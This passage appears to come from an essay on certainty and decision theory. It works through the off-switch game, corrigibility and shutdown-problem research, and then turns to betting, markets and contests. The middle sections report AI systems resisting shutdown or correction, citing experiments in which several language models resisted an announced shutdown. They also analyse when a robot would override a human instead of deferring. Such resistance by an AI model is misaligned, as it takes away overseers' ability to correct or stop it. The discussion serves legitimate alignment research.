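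Neth thinks such doubts are reasonable, because exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction. Good's guarantee of open-mindedness therefore depends on the agent being certain about how it will respond to what it learns. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case may also avoid evidence because it might mislead them.

### What else a fanatic needs

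Being sure that seven is prime makes nobody a fanatic, because fanatical commitment also needs a goal. Even certainty about how to reach a goal may not add much. Suppose a pilgrim values a cure at 100 units and believes that a visit to a shrine will provide it. The pilgrim must pay for the journey in money, health and neglected family whether or not the shrine works. With credence 0.9, the pilgrim will pay up to 90 units, and with credence 1, up to 100. A pilgrim who values the cure at 10,000 units will pay up to 9,000 with credence 0.9. Most of the willingness to sacrifice comes from how much the pilgrim wants the cure. (If the payoff is large enough, even a minute credence will do, but that is tiny-probability fanaticism.)

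Whether an agent acts on a goal depends on how much it values that goal compared with everything else it cares about. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, uses this point against the argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to preserve itself. Survival may help with one goal without serving the agent's goals as a whole, which could include respect for human preferences. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know which goals it has and how much weight it gives each one.

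Finally, an agent is fanatical only if it has no rule limiting what it will do to achieve its goal. A surgeon may be certain that a patient will die without a blood transfusion, and may care about the patient's life more than almost anything else, but still not give the transfusion if the patient refuses. The surgeon isn't a fanatic, because respect for consent limits what the surgeon will do to save a life.

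An agent that is certain becomes fanatically committed if its certainty supports a goal that outweighs its other values and nothing limits the resources it may use. Near-certainty can have the same result, as suggested by the fact that the agent with a credence of 0.99 was indifferent to the test.

### The off-switch game

When somebody who knows better tries to stop an agent, the attempt is evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot whose only aim is to maximize a human's utility. The robot can carry out an act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The act is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only credences about it.

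A rational human allows the act when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore gets the robot the larger of U and 0 in every case, and its gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. This gain is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot gives some credence to the act being good and some to its being bad. The human's decision works like a perfect test, and the gain is the value of the information it provides.

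The same plan as before is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, so acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2. Deferring is worth 8, which is 6 more than acting at once, because the human stops the plan in the bad case.

Now suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth +10. If the human never makes mistakes, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by deferring. But if the human mistakenly stops a good plan, say, 5% of the time, the robot expects 9.5 from deferring and 10 from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, for a robot certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

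How much human error an uncertain robot should tolerate depends on its credence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot has and to a human who chooses wrongly with a fixed probability. The table adds such a human to the example, with the same error rate for good and bad plans.

| Robot's credence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Gain from deferring | Human error rate above which acting is better |
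|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 9.96 | 9.99 | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot's incentive to ask the human before acting shrinks steadily as its credence rises, with no sudden change at 1. If the human errs one time in a hundred, a robot with credence 0.999 will act without asking, just as a robot with credence 1 will.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human of this kind. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

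σ² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to U) − |μ| × (the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. If the variance is zero, only the loss remains. But uncertainty alone doesn't give the robot a reason to leave the decision to the human. If it thought shutdowns were random, it would learn nothing from them.

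Less deference isn't always worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but adding too much doubt makes it ineffective, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of acts it can choose from.

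### Doubt about the wrong question

A robot can be very uncertain and still lack the doubt that would make it accept correction. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a robot that chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50.

In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot believes that the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot has the correct fifty-fifty credences about θ, but its formula makes the risky option worth 2 or 54, both better than the safe option. If the human orders a shutdown, which is worth 0, the robot has no incentive to obey, because it expects at least 2 from the risky option. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This is an average loss of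 2.5 units, more than the 2 units that the game can yield at best, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

The robot ignores the order because it gives credence zero to having the wrong formula. Suppose it gave the correct formula a credence of 1%, and thought that the human would order a shutdown by mistake one time in 200. After the order, it would think there was about an even chance that the risky option was worth −50. Going ahead would be worth about −11, so it would prefer to shut down. This is Lindley's advice about leaving a little probability for the unexpected, applied to the robot's own goal.

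Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover Carey's robot, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about U come from a correct model. Carey objects that people most need an off switch when other safeguards have failed, and that by then the model may well have failed too. His game proves that the guarantee can fail, but it doesn't show how often real systems would have such errors.

One remedy is to program the robot to obey a shutdown order whatever it calculates. In Carey's game this restores a positive expected result of 0.9, because the human can get 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one. But the rule doesn't change what the faulty robot would prefer, so it works only while that robot has no other way of acting on its mistake. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes a sound robot shut down too and produce nothing. If the reward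 exactly matches what the robot would have received by continuing, its behaviour can depend on trivial advantages and disadvantages.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a more vivid version of the problem, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure what that colour is but certain that it should make paperclips.

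The blog post is about a dispute between two research groups. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, hopes to keep AI systems under control by making them uncertain about human preferences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, replies that such uncertainty won't last. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* states the objection in detail. Suppose an agent is unsure which of two goals is right, and no outcome serves both well. If it compromises between them, it might score 0.4 out of 1 on whichever is right, while humans who know the right goal might score 0.7. The agent would prefer to let the humans take over. But if it could learn the right goal first and pursue it alone, it might score 1. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it may not want to defer now.

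Giving an agent doubts about its goal that it can never resolve doesn't make it more open to correction. If no observation bears on those doubts, human behaviour doesn't either, so the agent has nothing to gain by deferring to humans. It will act as though it had a single fixed goal, the average of the candidate goals weighted by its credences.

This objection is less damaging than it appears, because an agent that has correctly worked out what people want hardly needs their correction. Arbital accepts that a prior which reliably led to human values would practically solve the alignment problem. The danger comes from a prior that leads to other values, which is Carey's case again, except that the agent has now seen all the evidence. The off-switch game therefore gives a sound argument for deference while the agent is learning, but it doesn't protect against errors in the assumptions the agent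 learns from.

### Human mistakes and private information

Even with a correct model, an uncertain robot may have little to gain from asking. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which a robot assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The robot spreads its credence evenly over the hotel's possible values to her, from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5, because she would turn the hotel down one time in ten. But if the robot mistakes her yes for a no, or her no for a yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking.

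*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) changes how the robot learns what a person wants. The robot learns from the person's comparisons between options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The person can't reliably tell similar options apart and sometimes picks the worse one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot will leave the final decision to such a person only if it is uncertain about their utility.

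A system that predicts a single score for each option, as standard neural networks do, doesn't represent this uncertainty. If it predicts that an act is good, then by its own calculation a veto can only be a mistake. According to the result, representing uncertainty is necessary for the robot to defer but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Later in 2025, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* described another source of apparent human error. Companies often train language models on human choices between two answers, without letting the person say that the answers aren't comparable. Someone forced to choose between incomparable answers may choose differently the next time. A learning system will treat the reversal as irrational, which weakens its reason to defer to people. The paper proposes letting people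 leave options unranked.

The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

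| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best reply is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The best joint policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask about modern code, which is worth 7/4. So an assistant that shares the human's goal, is unsure about the outcome and faces a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without asking. This policy combines what the two of them know and doesn't depend on the assistant being overconfident.

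If the assistant could tell the human which type of code it had, the human could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, the better-informed side can make every decision without loss. An assistant that knows everything its operator knows therefore never needs to defer. But when each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant defer less often.

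### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

Uncertainty is an unreliable basis for accepting correction, so some researchers look for designs in which an agent would accept correction even when it is certain. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about why this is difficult. They show that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

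Thorstad replies that in the theorem he examines, nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down. A request from people who are plainly alarmed is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. An agent that updates on the request may come to prefer shutdown, and one that cares about human preferences has a further reason to comply. The alarm can only change the agent's mind about the danger if it already gave such a disaster some credence, because updating on evidence can't raise a credence of zero. Caring about human preferences can lead the agent to comply even without any doubt, since it can respect a request that it is certain is mistaken.

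Thorstad also doubts that existing experiments show entrenched resistance. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen language models resisted an announced shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When instructed to comply with shutdown requests, two of the three resisted 2% of the time or less, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening, eliminated resistance in three leading models. For most of the models, the resistance looks more like confusion about the instructions than commitment to a goal.

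One design based on Thornley's work gives an agent preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well however long it runs, but has no preference for running longer. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins, and the agents came close to the best possible result for each length. Thorstad objects that the indifference can make an agent perform much worse. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that chooses between the two lengths at random averages about 50, while an ordinary agent would always choose the long game. Whether the design is worth using despite this loss depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown.

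*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for changing any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown. Unlike the off-switch game, the method doesn't require the agent to already be pursuing the human's utility.

Another approach ranks obedience above the task. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a fixed bonus for shutting down can't work, because the agent should want to shut down only when the human asks. They propose making that preference depend on the instruction and giving it lexical priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for ignoring a shutdown instruction. Their framework does this by making some values infinitely larger than others. Some philosophers want to use infinite quantities for credences, and this framework uses them for an agent's goals.

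Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gets a similar result with ordinary numbers. The agent has separate scores for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Deference has the largest weight and the task the smallest, and the task's payoff is bounded. If that payoff ranges from −10 to 10 and has weight 1, Nayebi's conditions allow weights of 43 for deference, 22 for truthfulness and 21 for caution. Waiting for the human instead of acting then adds 86 to the total and lowers the truthfulness, caution and task scores by at most 85 combined. The agent therefore waits even if it is certain that its plan is good and that the human is about to make a mistake.

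Nayebi's design limits the task's payoff and leaves the agent's credences alone. Without that limit, some plan could always be valuable enough to outweigh the safety rules. Nayebi also proves that when the agent has to learn the scores from data, its chance of breaking a safety rule in a single decision is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning, so the guarantee weakens as the learned scores become less accurate.

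The design also relies more on the human. Nayebi proves that accepting correction and being beneficial are logically independent, so an agent can defer perfectly and still do more harm than good. To show that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the human reliably stops any act that looks worse than shutting down. The agent waits for the human's decision whenever it can, however poor the human's judgment, so a car built this way would also wait for the toddler's decision.

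## How certain agents gain and lose through bets, shared decisions and bargaining

In the off-switch game, one side makes the final decision. Two parties can instead share control of one decision-maker, in which case they must agree on how much weight each gets. If their beliefs differ, the best agreement includes a bet, and a party with an extreme credence will stake all its weight on that bet.

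### Two parties and one decision-maker

The economist John Harsanyi showed that if several parties share the same beliefs, a machine acting for them should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. Its policy is then Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that fixed weights aren't enough when beliefs differ. A Pareto-optimal machine then has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has observed.

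Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate this in *Servant of Many Masters* with a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each of them values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split is worth 20 to each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that maximizes a sum of their utilities with fixed weights can't follow that policy, because the colour doesn't affect the sum. Ties aside, it will always split the cake or always give it all to the same person. But if the weights start equal and Alice's rises to 0.9 when the cake turns out to be red, giving her all of it scores 27 and splitting it scores 20.

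The proof has three steps.

1. Because the parties can also choose a policy at random, any Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities, with each expectation calculated from that party's own beliefs.
2. A single agent would maximize the same sum if it thought that a hidden coin, biased according to the weights, had decided between two possibilities: the world works as Alice thinks and her utility is what counts, or it works as Bob thinks and his is.
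3. That agent would update on its observations by Bayes' rule. Its credence in Alice's possibility would therefore be proportional to her starting weight times the probability she gave to the observations.

The third step is ordinary conditionalization, so a weight of zero is as permanent as a credence of zero. Suppose a party that is certain every toss of a coin will land heads shares a machine with a rival that gives each toss an even chance, and they start with equal weights. After ten heads, the rival's weight has shrunk by a factor of 2^10 and the certain party's hasn't changed, so the certain party leads by 1,024 to 1. But a single tail reduces the certain party's weight to zero, and no later run of heads can restore it. The certain party has no objection to these terms at the outset, because it thinks it is giving up control only in situations that can't arise.

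The next table compares it with two parties that are slightly less sure, each facing the same rival.

| Party's credence in heads on each toss | Lead over the rival after ten heads | Lead if the eleventh toss is a tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 to 1 | None: its weight is 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,014 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 357 to 1 | 71 to 1 |

Going from 0.999 to full certainty raises the party's relative weight by only about 1% after ten heads, but makes it lose all its weight after one tail. The party's lead is large partly because its rival never learns from the run of heads. A rival that started out treating every bias of the coin as equally likely would have given ten heads in a row a probability of 1/11, and would trail the certain party by only 11 to 1.

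The theorem specifies how the weights should change but not where they should start. As Critch notes, even a policy that ignores one party completely is Pareto-optimal. He also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and that neither wants to change its mind in response. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she might do better to give up some weight in exchange for what he knows. A party with credence 1 has no reason to make that trade, since it expects the information to be useless. The theorem also doesn't ensure that parties report their beliefs honestly. Pretending to be certain seems a poor strategy, though, because the machine would take away the liar's weight as soon as something the liar had called impossible happened.

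### How far luck can carry a certain agent

The rival can calculate in advance how likely a lead of 1,024 to 1 is. By the rival's estimate, each toss is equally likely to double the certain party's relative weight or reduce it to zero, so on average the relative weight stays the same. This holds whatever the two parties believe. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves the general result that the odds against a true hypothesis neither rise nor fall on average.

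It follows that if the rival's beliefs are true, the chance that the certain party's relative weight *ever* grows k-fold is at most 1/k. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) gives an informal proof that treats the relative weight as a gambler's wealth. In the proof, a very large number of gamblers each start with $1, play a game that is fair or worse, and stop once they reach $k. Stopping early can't make the game favourable, so their average wealth is never more than $1. If more than one gambler in k had reached $k, those gamblers alone would bring the average above $1.

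The bound covers a game of any length, so patience doesn't help. Ville himself called the result the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), because a gambler who starts with one unit and keeps betting until he has won the casino's entire capital will probably fail. (Logical induction rests on a related idea, since it rules out traders whose possible winnings grow forever while their possible losses don't.)

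The bound is almost exact for the coin. The certain party's relative weight grows at least 1,000-fold only if the first ten tosses all land heads, which has a probability of 1/1,024. This is slightly below the bound of 1/1,000 because the relative weight jumps from 512 to 1,024 times its starting value on the tenth head. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, 2026) gives an exact formula for such gaps.

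Ville's inequality limits the chance of a large lead only when the rival's beliefs are true. If the coin really lands heads 90% of the time, the certain party has a 35% chance of seeing ten heads in a row. That run would give it a 1,024-fold lead over a rival that kept assigning heads a 50% chance, but only a 2.9-fold lead over one that knew the true chance. Against an accurate rival, the certain party's average gain is zero.

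A large enough group of agents who are each certain of a different outcome will always include a winner. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari 2019) describes traders who each believe that a fair coin will produce a different, fully determined sequence. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, so if there are 1,024 such traders, exactly one will be right about every toss and the rest will lose everything. Anyone who meets only the winner will see a trader who was always certain and never wrong, although the trader knew nothing about the coin. If the winner is equally certain about the next ten tosses, the chance of being right about all of them is 1 in 1,024.

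Suppose one more agent, who thinks the coin is fair, joins the 1,024 certain agents, and all 1,025 start with the same weight. After ten tosses the winner holds 1,024/1,025 of the total and the agent who thinks the coin is fair holds 1/1,025. But the certain agents together held 1,024/1,025 at the start, so they have gained nothing as a group, and the winner's gain came from the other certain agents. Looking only at winners therefore makes certainty seem far more profitable than it is.

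### Staking everything

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while he can still bet on them at even money. If the wire is always right, he should stake everything every time, and he will double his money with each bet. If the wire is right only with probability q, staking everything still gives him the highest *expected* capital, which after N bets is (2q)^N times what he started with, but he is certain to go broke if he keeps doing it indefinitely.

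Kelly's alternative is to maximize the rate at which capital grows in the long run. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of his capital multiplies it by 1 + f when he wins and by 1 − f when he loses, so the growth rate is

q × log(1 + f) + (1 − q) × log(1 − f).

This is greatest when f = 2q − 1. With a wire that is right 99% of the time, the gambler should stake 98% of his money and keep 2%. At even money, this has the same effect as putting 99% on the team the wire names and 1% on the other, so he is betting in proportion to his beliefs. Kelly found that whatever the odds, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler does best by ignoring the posted odds and dividing his money according to the probabilities.

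A bettor who is certain that the wire is right stakes all their money every round. If the wire is actually right with probability 99% in each round, the probability that the bettor still has money after 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

| Result of 100 rounds | Probability | Certain bettor's capital, from $1 | Kelly bettor's capital, from $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No losses | 0.37 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4.6 × 10^29 |
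| One loss | 0.37 | 0 | 4.7 × 10^27 |
| Two losses | 0.18 | 0 | 4.7 × 10^25 |

If there are no losses, the certain bettor ends up 2.7 times as rich as the Kelly bettor. The chance of that is 1/2.7, exactly the maximum that Ville's inequality allows. After 1,000 rounds, the certain bettor's chance of having any money left would be about 1 in 23,000.

However, an agent with the correct credence of 0.99 will also stake everything if it cares only about expected money. Staking everything is ruinous only for a gambler who reinvests. Kelly considers a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and over 100 weeks he will make about $98 on average. A bettor who is certain of winning will do just as well with the same allowance. False certainty is therefore much less dangerous to an agent with a regular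 income from someone else than to one that depends on its past winnings.

### When markets favour accurate traders

Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the early 1950s that markets reward accuracy, because traders with bad forecasts keep losing money to traders with good ones. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos study this claim in a simple market in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025). In each period exactly one of several states occurs, and each state has an asset that pays out only if that state occurs. Agents divide all their wealth among the assets. When a state occurs, the ratio between two agents' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the shares of wealth they had put on that state's asset. Prices affect both agents equally, so they cancel out.

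An agent that wants its wealth to grow as fast as possible divides its wealth among the possible states in proportion to its credences, as Kelly's gambler does. The relative wealth of two such agents then follows the likelihood ratio, just as relative weight does in Critch's theorem. An agent with credence zero in a state bets nothing on it, so it loses everything the first time that state occurs.

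Agents that are certain of a probability lose money more slowly than agents that are certain of an outcome. An example compares three agents with a fourth that knows from the start that a coin lands heads exactly 60% of the time. The first two are certain of a wrong probability. The third starts out considering every possible bias equally likely and learns from the tosses.

| Agent | Wealth relative to the informed agent after 1,000 tosses | After 100,000 tosses |
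|---|---|---|
| Certain that the chance of heads is 50% | About 1/560,000,000 | Effectively nothing |
| Certain that it is 59% | 0.81 | About one billionth |
| Learner | 0.04 | 0.004 |

After 1,000 tosses, the agent that is certain of 59% is about 21 times as rich as the learner, which lost money early on by betting on hypotheses that turned out to be false. The learner typically makes better forecasts from roughly the 2,400th toss onwards, but it doesn't become richer until about the 23,000th. In between, the dogmatic agent has more money than the accuracy of its current forecasts would justify, because it built up an early lead by being nearly right. The agent that is certain of 50% also gains an early lead, but the learner typically overtakes it after roughly 100 tosses.

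The learner's wealth also keeps shrinking relative to the informed agent's forever, though ever more slowly. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) found that when two Bayesian learners both include the truth among the hypotheses they consider, the market favors the one with fewer parameters to learn. An agent that rules out most possibilities but happens to keep the true one will therefore take a larger share of the wealth than an agent that rules out nothing.

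An agent loses more by ruling out the truth. Easley and colleagues compare Bayesians with "no-regret" learners. These algorithms assume nothing about how the states arise, but their average shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight shrinks towards zero. A Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth drives these algorithms out of the market. If the list omits the truth, the algorithms eventually drive out the Bayesian, however close its nearest hypothesis is. Small random mistakes in updating are also enough to ruin the Bayesian.

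Their remedies resemble Lindley's advice. One changes the updating rule so that no hypothesis's weight gets too close to zero. In a steady world, this costs the agent only a fixed amount in total, no matter how long it trades. If the world switches from one of the agent's hypotheses to another, the modified agent recovers quickly, whereas an ordinary Bayesian may have become so sure of the old hypothesis that it keeps losing for a very long time. The other remedy has the agent run a no-regret algorithm alongside its own model and switch to the algorithm if the model falls too far behind. Both remedies protect the agent at little cost, at least if it expects to trade for long.

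These results assume that everyone is trying to make wealth grow as fast as possible. Real investors save at different rates and dislike risk to different degrees. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) lets agents choose how much to save and shows that, among equally patient agents, the inaccurate ones are still driven out. Blume and Easley reached a similar conclusion for complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible state. They explain that as accurate traders get richer, prices come to reflect those traders' views. In incomplete markets, however, the result can fail, and attitudes to risk can then affect who survives.

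Traders with false beliefs can also prosper because accurate traders are too cautious to exploit them. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) models "noise traders", who mistake meaningless signals for information about prices. In the model, two assets pay identical, safe dividends. One has a fixed price, but the price of the other moves with the noise traders' moods. An accurate trader who buys the second asset when it is cheap may have to sell it after the noise traders' pessimism has pushed its price even lower. This risk deters accurate traders and keeps the price low. If the noise traders are optimistic on average, they hold more of the cheap asset and can earn higher average returns than the accurate traders.

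The noise traders are rewarded for their error, but their advantage comes from being unpredictable, which is nearly the opposite of being dogmatic. De Long and colleagues point out that if next period's price were certain, the two sides would be completely certain of conflicting views about returns. Each would want to bet an unlimited amount against the other, so the model would have no equilibrium.

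Misjudging risk is closer to overconfidence. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) shows that traders who are wrong about how much returns vary can come to hold most of the wealth with probability close to one, if they don't affect prices. Kelly's formula helps explain how this could happen. If an even-money bet wins 60% of the time, an investor's wealth grows fastest with a stake of 20% of it on each bet. An accurate but very cautious investor might stake only 5%, and would have 2.4 times the starting capital after 60 wins and 40 losses. An equally cautious investor who thought the chance of winning was about 84% would stake 20% and end up with 7.5 times the starting capital, because the false belief makes up for excessive caution. But an investor who was certain of winning would stake everything and go broke at the first loss.

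Massari's main model comes closest to a market that favours dogmatists. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball, and after each draw the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the urn's contents, so they always know the true chance of red. Each unskilled trader is certain of a fixed chance, different from everyone else's, and never changes it. If all the traders are fairly tolerant of risk, the unskilled ones save more as a group, because each expects high returns from a future he is convinced will happen. Massari shows that the skilled traders very probably end up with nothing. The survivors are the few unskilled traders whose fixed belief happens to match the long-run share of red balls, so almost every dogmatist loses even though the dogmatists win as a group. Prices still come to reflect the true probabilities, and the result requires an infinite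 variety of beliefs, so it is a weak reason to expect a particular stubborn trader to succeed.

### Overconfidence in contests

A trader in these markets can't frighten anyone into handing over money, but an agent in a contest over territory or a contract can win because a stronger rival stays away. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models such contests. Two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both lose an amount c, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each individual claims if it thinks it is the stronger, but it sees the rival's strength with some error and may also overestimate or underestimate its own.

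Overconfidence helps a weaker individual because a stronger rival will sometimes misjudge the situation and stay out. If the weaker individual claims a resource and gains 3 when the rival stays out but loses 1 when the rival fights, it gains on average as long as the rival stays out more than a quarter of the time. An accurate individual that claims only when it believes it would win a fight misses these opportunities. If the resource were worth only a third of what a fight takes away, the rival would have to stay out more than three-quarters of the time.

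In the simplest version of the model, the outcome depends on r/c:

- Above 3/2, everyone evolves to be overconfident, by an amount equal to the typical error in judging rivals.
- Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals can persist. So can an accurate population, but only if errors in judging rivals are small enough.
- Below 1/3, underconfidence can take over the whole population, although a mixture of accurate and very underconfident individuals is sometimes possible.

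When errors follow a bell curve instead, overconfidence prevails once r/c exceeds about 0.7, and accurate self-assessment is stable only at a single exact ratio. The threshold falls to about 0.45 if conflict harms winners only a fifth as much as losers. Greater uncertainty about rivals makes a larger bias advantageous, in either direction. Johnson and Fowler infer that people will tend to be most overconfident when they understand the situation least. This is plausible, but the model alone can't establish it.

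The model also includes certainty as a limiting case. An individual with infinite overconfidence makes a claim against every rival, and so behaves like the Hawk in the older Hawk–Dove game, in which Hawks always fight and Doves always retreat. Johnson and Fowler found that somewhat overconfident individuals always beat both Hawks and Doves. Moderately overconfident individuals still back away from rivals that look much stronger, whereas Hawks never back away and are harmed in every fight. The model therefore supports limited overconfidence and counts against complete certainty of winning.

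No agent in this model tries to look stronger than it is. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) added bluffing in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* and found that it tends to evolve to a higher level than overconfidence. This makes sense because a bluffer can impress a rival without deceiving itself. Bluffing did less well when the model included a punishment for it.

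### Commitment and the game of chicken

A bluffer can still back down when someone calls the bluff. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can sometimes do better by giving up that power, as long as the other side can see that he has. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer and $16,000 to the seller. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000. The seller knows that the buyer would refuse it, and might as well accept $16,000.

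Schelling's buyer has changed what it would cost him to give way, without having any false beliefs. But an agent that can't be persuaded it will ever have to give way may be in the same position without making a bet, as the game of chicken shows. Two drivers head straight for each other. If only one yields, that driver loses 1 and the other wins 1. If both yield, both get 0, and if neither does, they crash and lose 10 each.

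A driver who thinks the other will yield with probability p does better to go straight only if p is above 0.9. So a driver with credence 0.95 and a driver with credence 1 will both start by going straight. If the other driver then visibly locks the steering wheel, the driver with credence 0.95 changes its mind and yields. The driver with credence 1 assigns probability zero to the other going straight, so it explains the locked wheel some other way and keeps going. If other drivers know this and yield because of it, they make its belief true, and its influence over the outcome doesn't come from having predicted them accurately beforehand.

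How much a player gains by being immovable depends on how many others are immovable too. Let x be the share of immovable players in a large population whose members meet at random. Flexible players recognise immovable ones and yield to them, as they do to each other. An immovable player wins 1 from each flexible player and loses 10 to each immovable one, for an average of (1 − x) − 10x. A flexible player loses 1 to each immovable player and gets 0 otherwise, for an average of −x. Immovable players therefore do better than flexible ones only while x is below one tenth.

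| Immovable share of the population | Average for an immovable player | Average for a flexible player |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.89 | −0.01 |
| 5% | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 20% | −1.20 | −0.20 |

When 5% of people are immovable, the immovable players gain a total of 2.25 for every 100 people, and the flexible players lose a total of 4.75. If people copy whichever type is doing better, the immovable share will settle at 10%, where both types are worse off than if no one were immovable. If each player lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, the share would settle at 1%.

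An agent whose certainty makes it immovable also gains nothing from it if other players can't tell. If fewer than a tenth of drivers are immovable and the flexible ones can't tell which, some flexible drivers do better by going straight too. They will do so until a tenth of all drivers are going straight, at which point everyone averages −0.1, whether immovable or not. A flexible agent that convincingly pretends to be immovable gains as much as one that is known to be immovable, and can still swerve at the last moment. The pretence is harder to keep up when the same players meet repeatedly, because a single swerve reveals it.

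An immovable party could use the same tactic when it negotiates over a shared machine, by refusing to take part unless it starts with, say, ten times the other party's weight. The other party may agree if it has no good alternative. But if the immovable party is also certain that the coin will land heads, the first tail will reduce its weight to zero, however large it was. The other party would then depend on the loser keeping to the agreement. Critch and Russell note that such contracts are useful only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. A party that gave probability zero to losing may well decide that the machine is faulty or that someone has cheated.

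## How agents that never change their minds move the opinions of others

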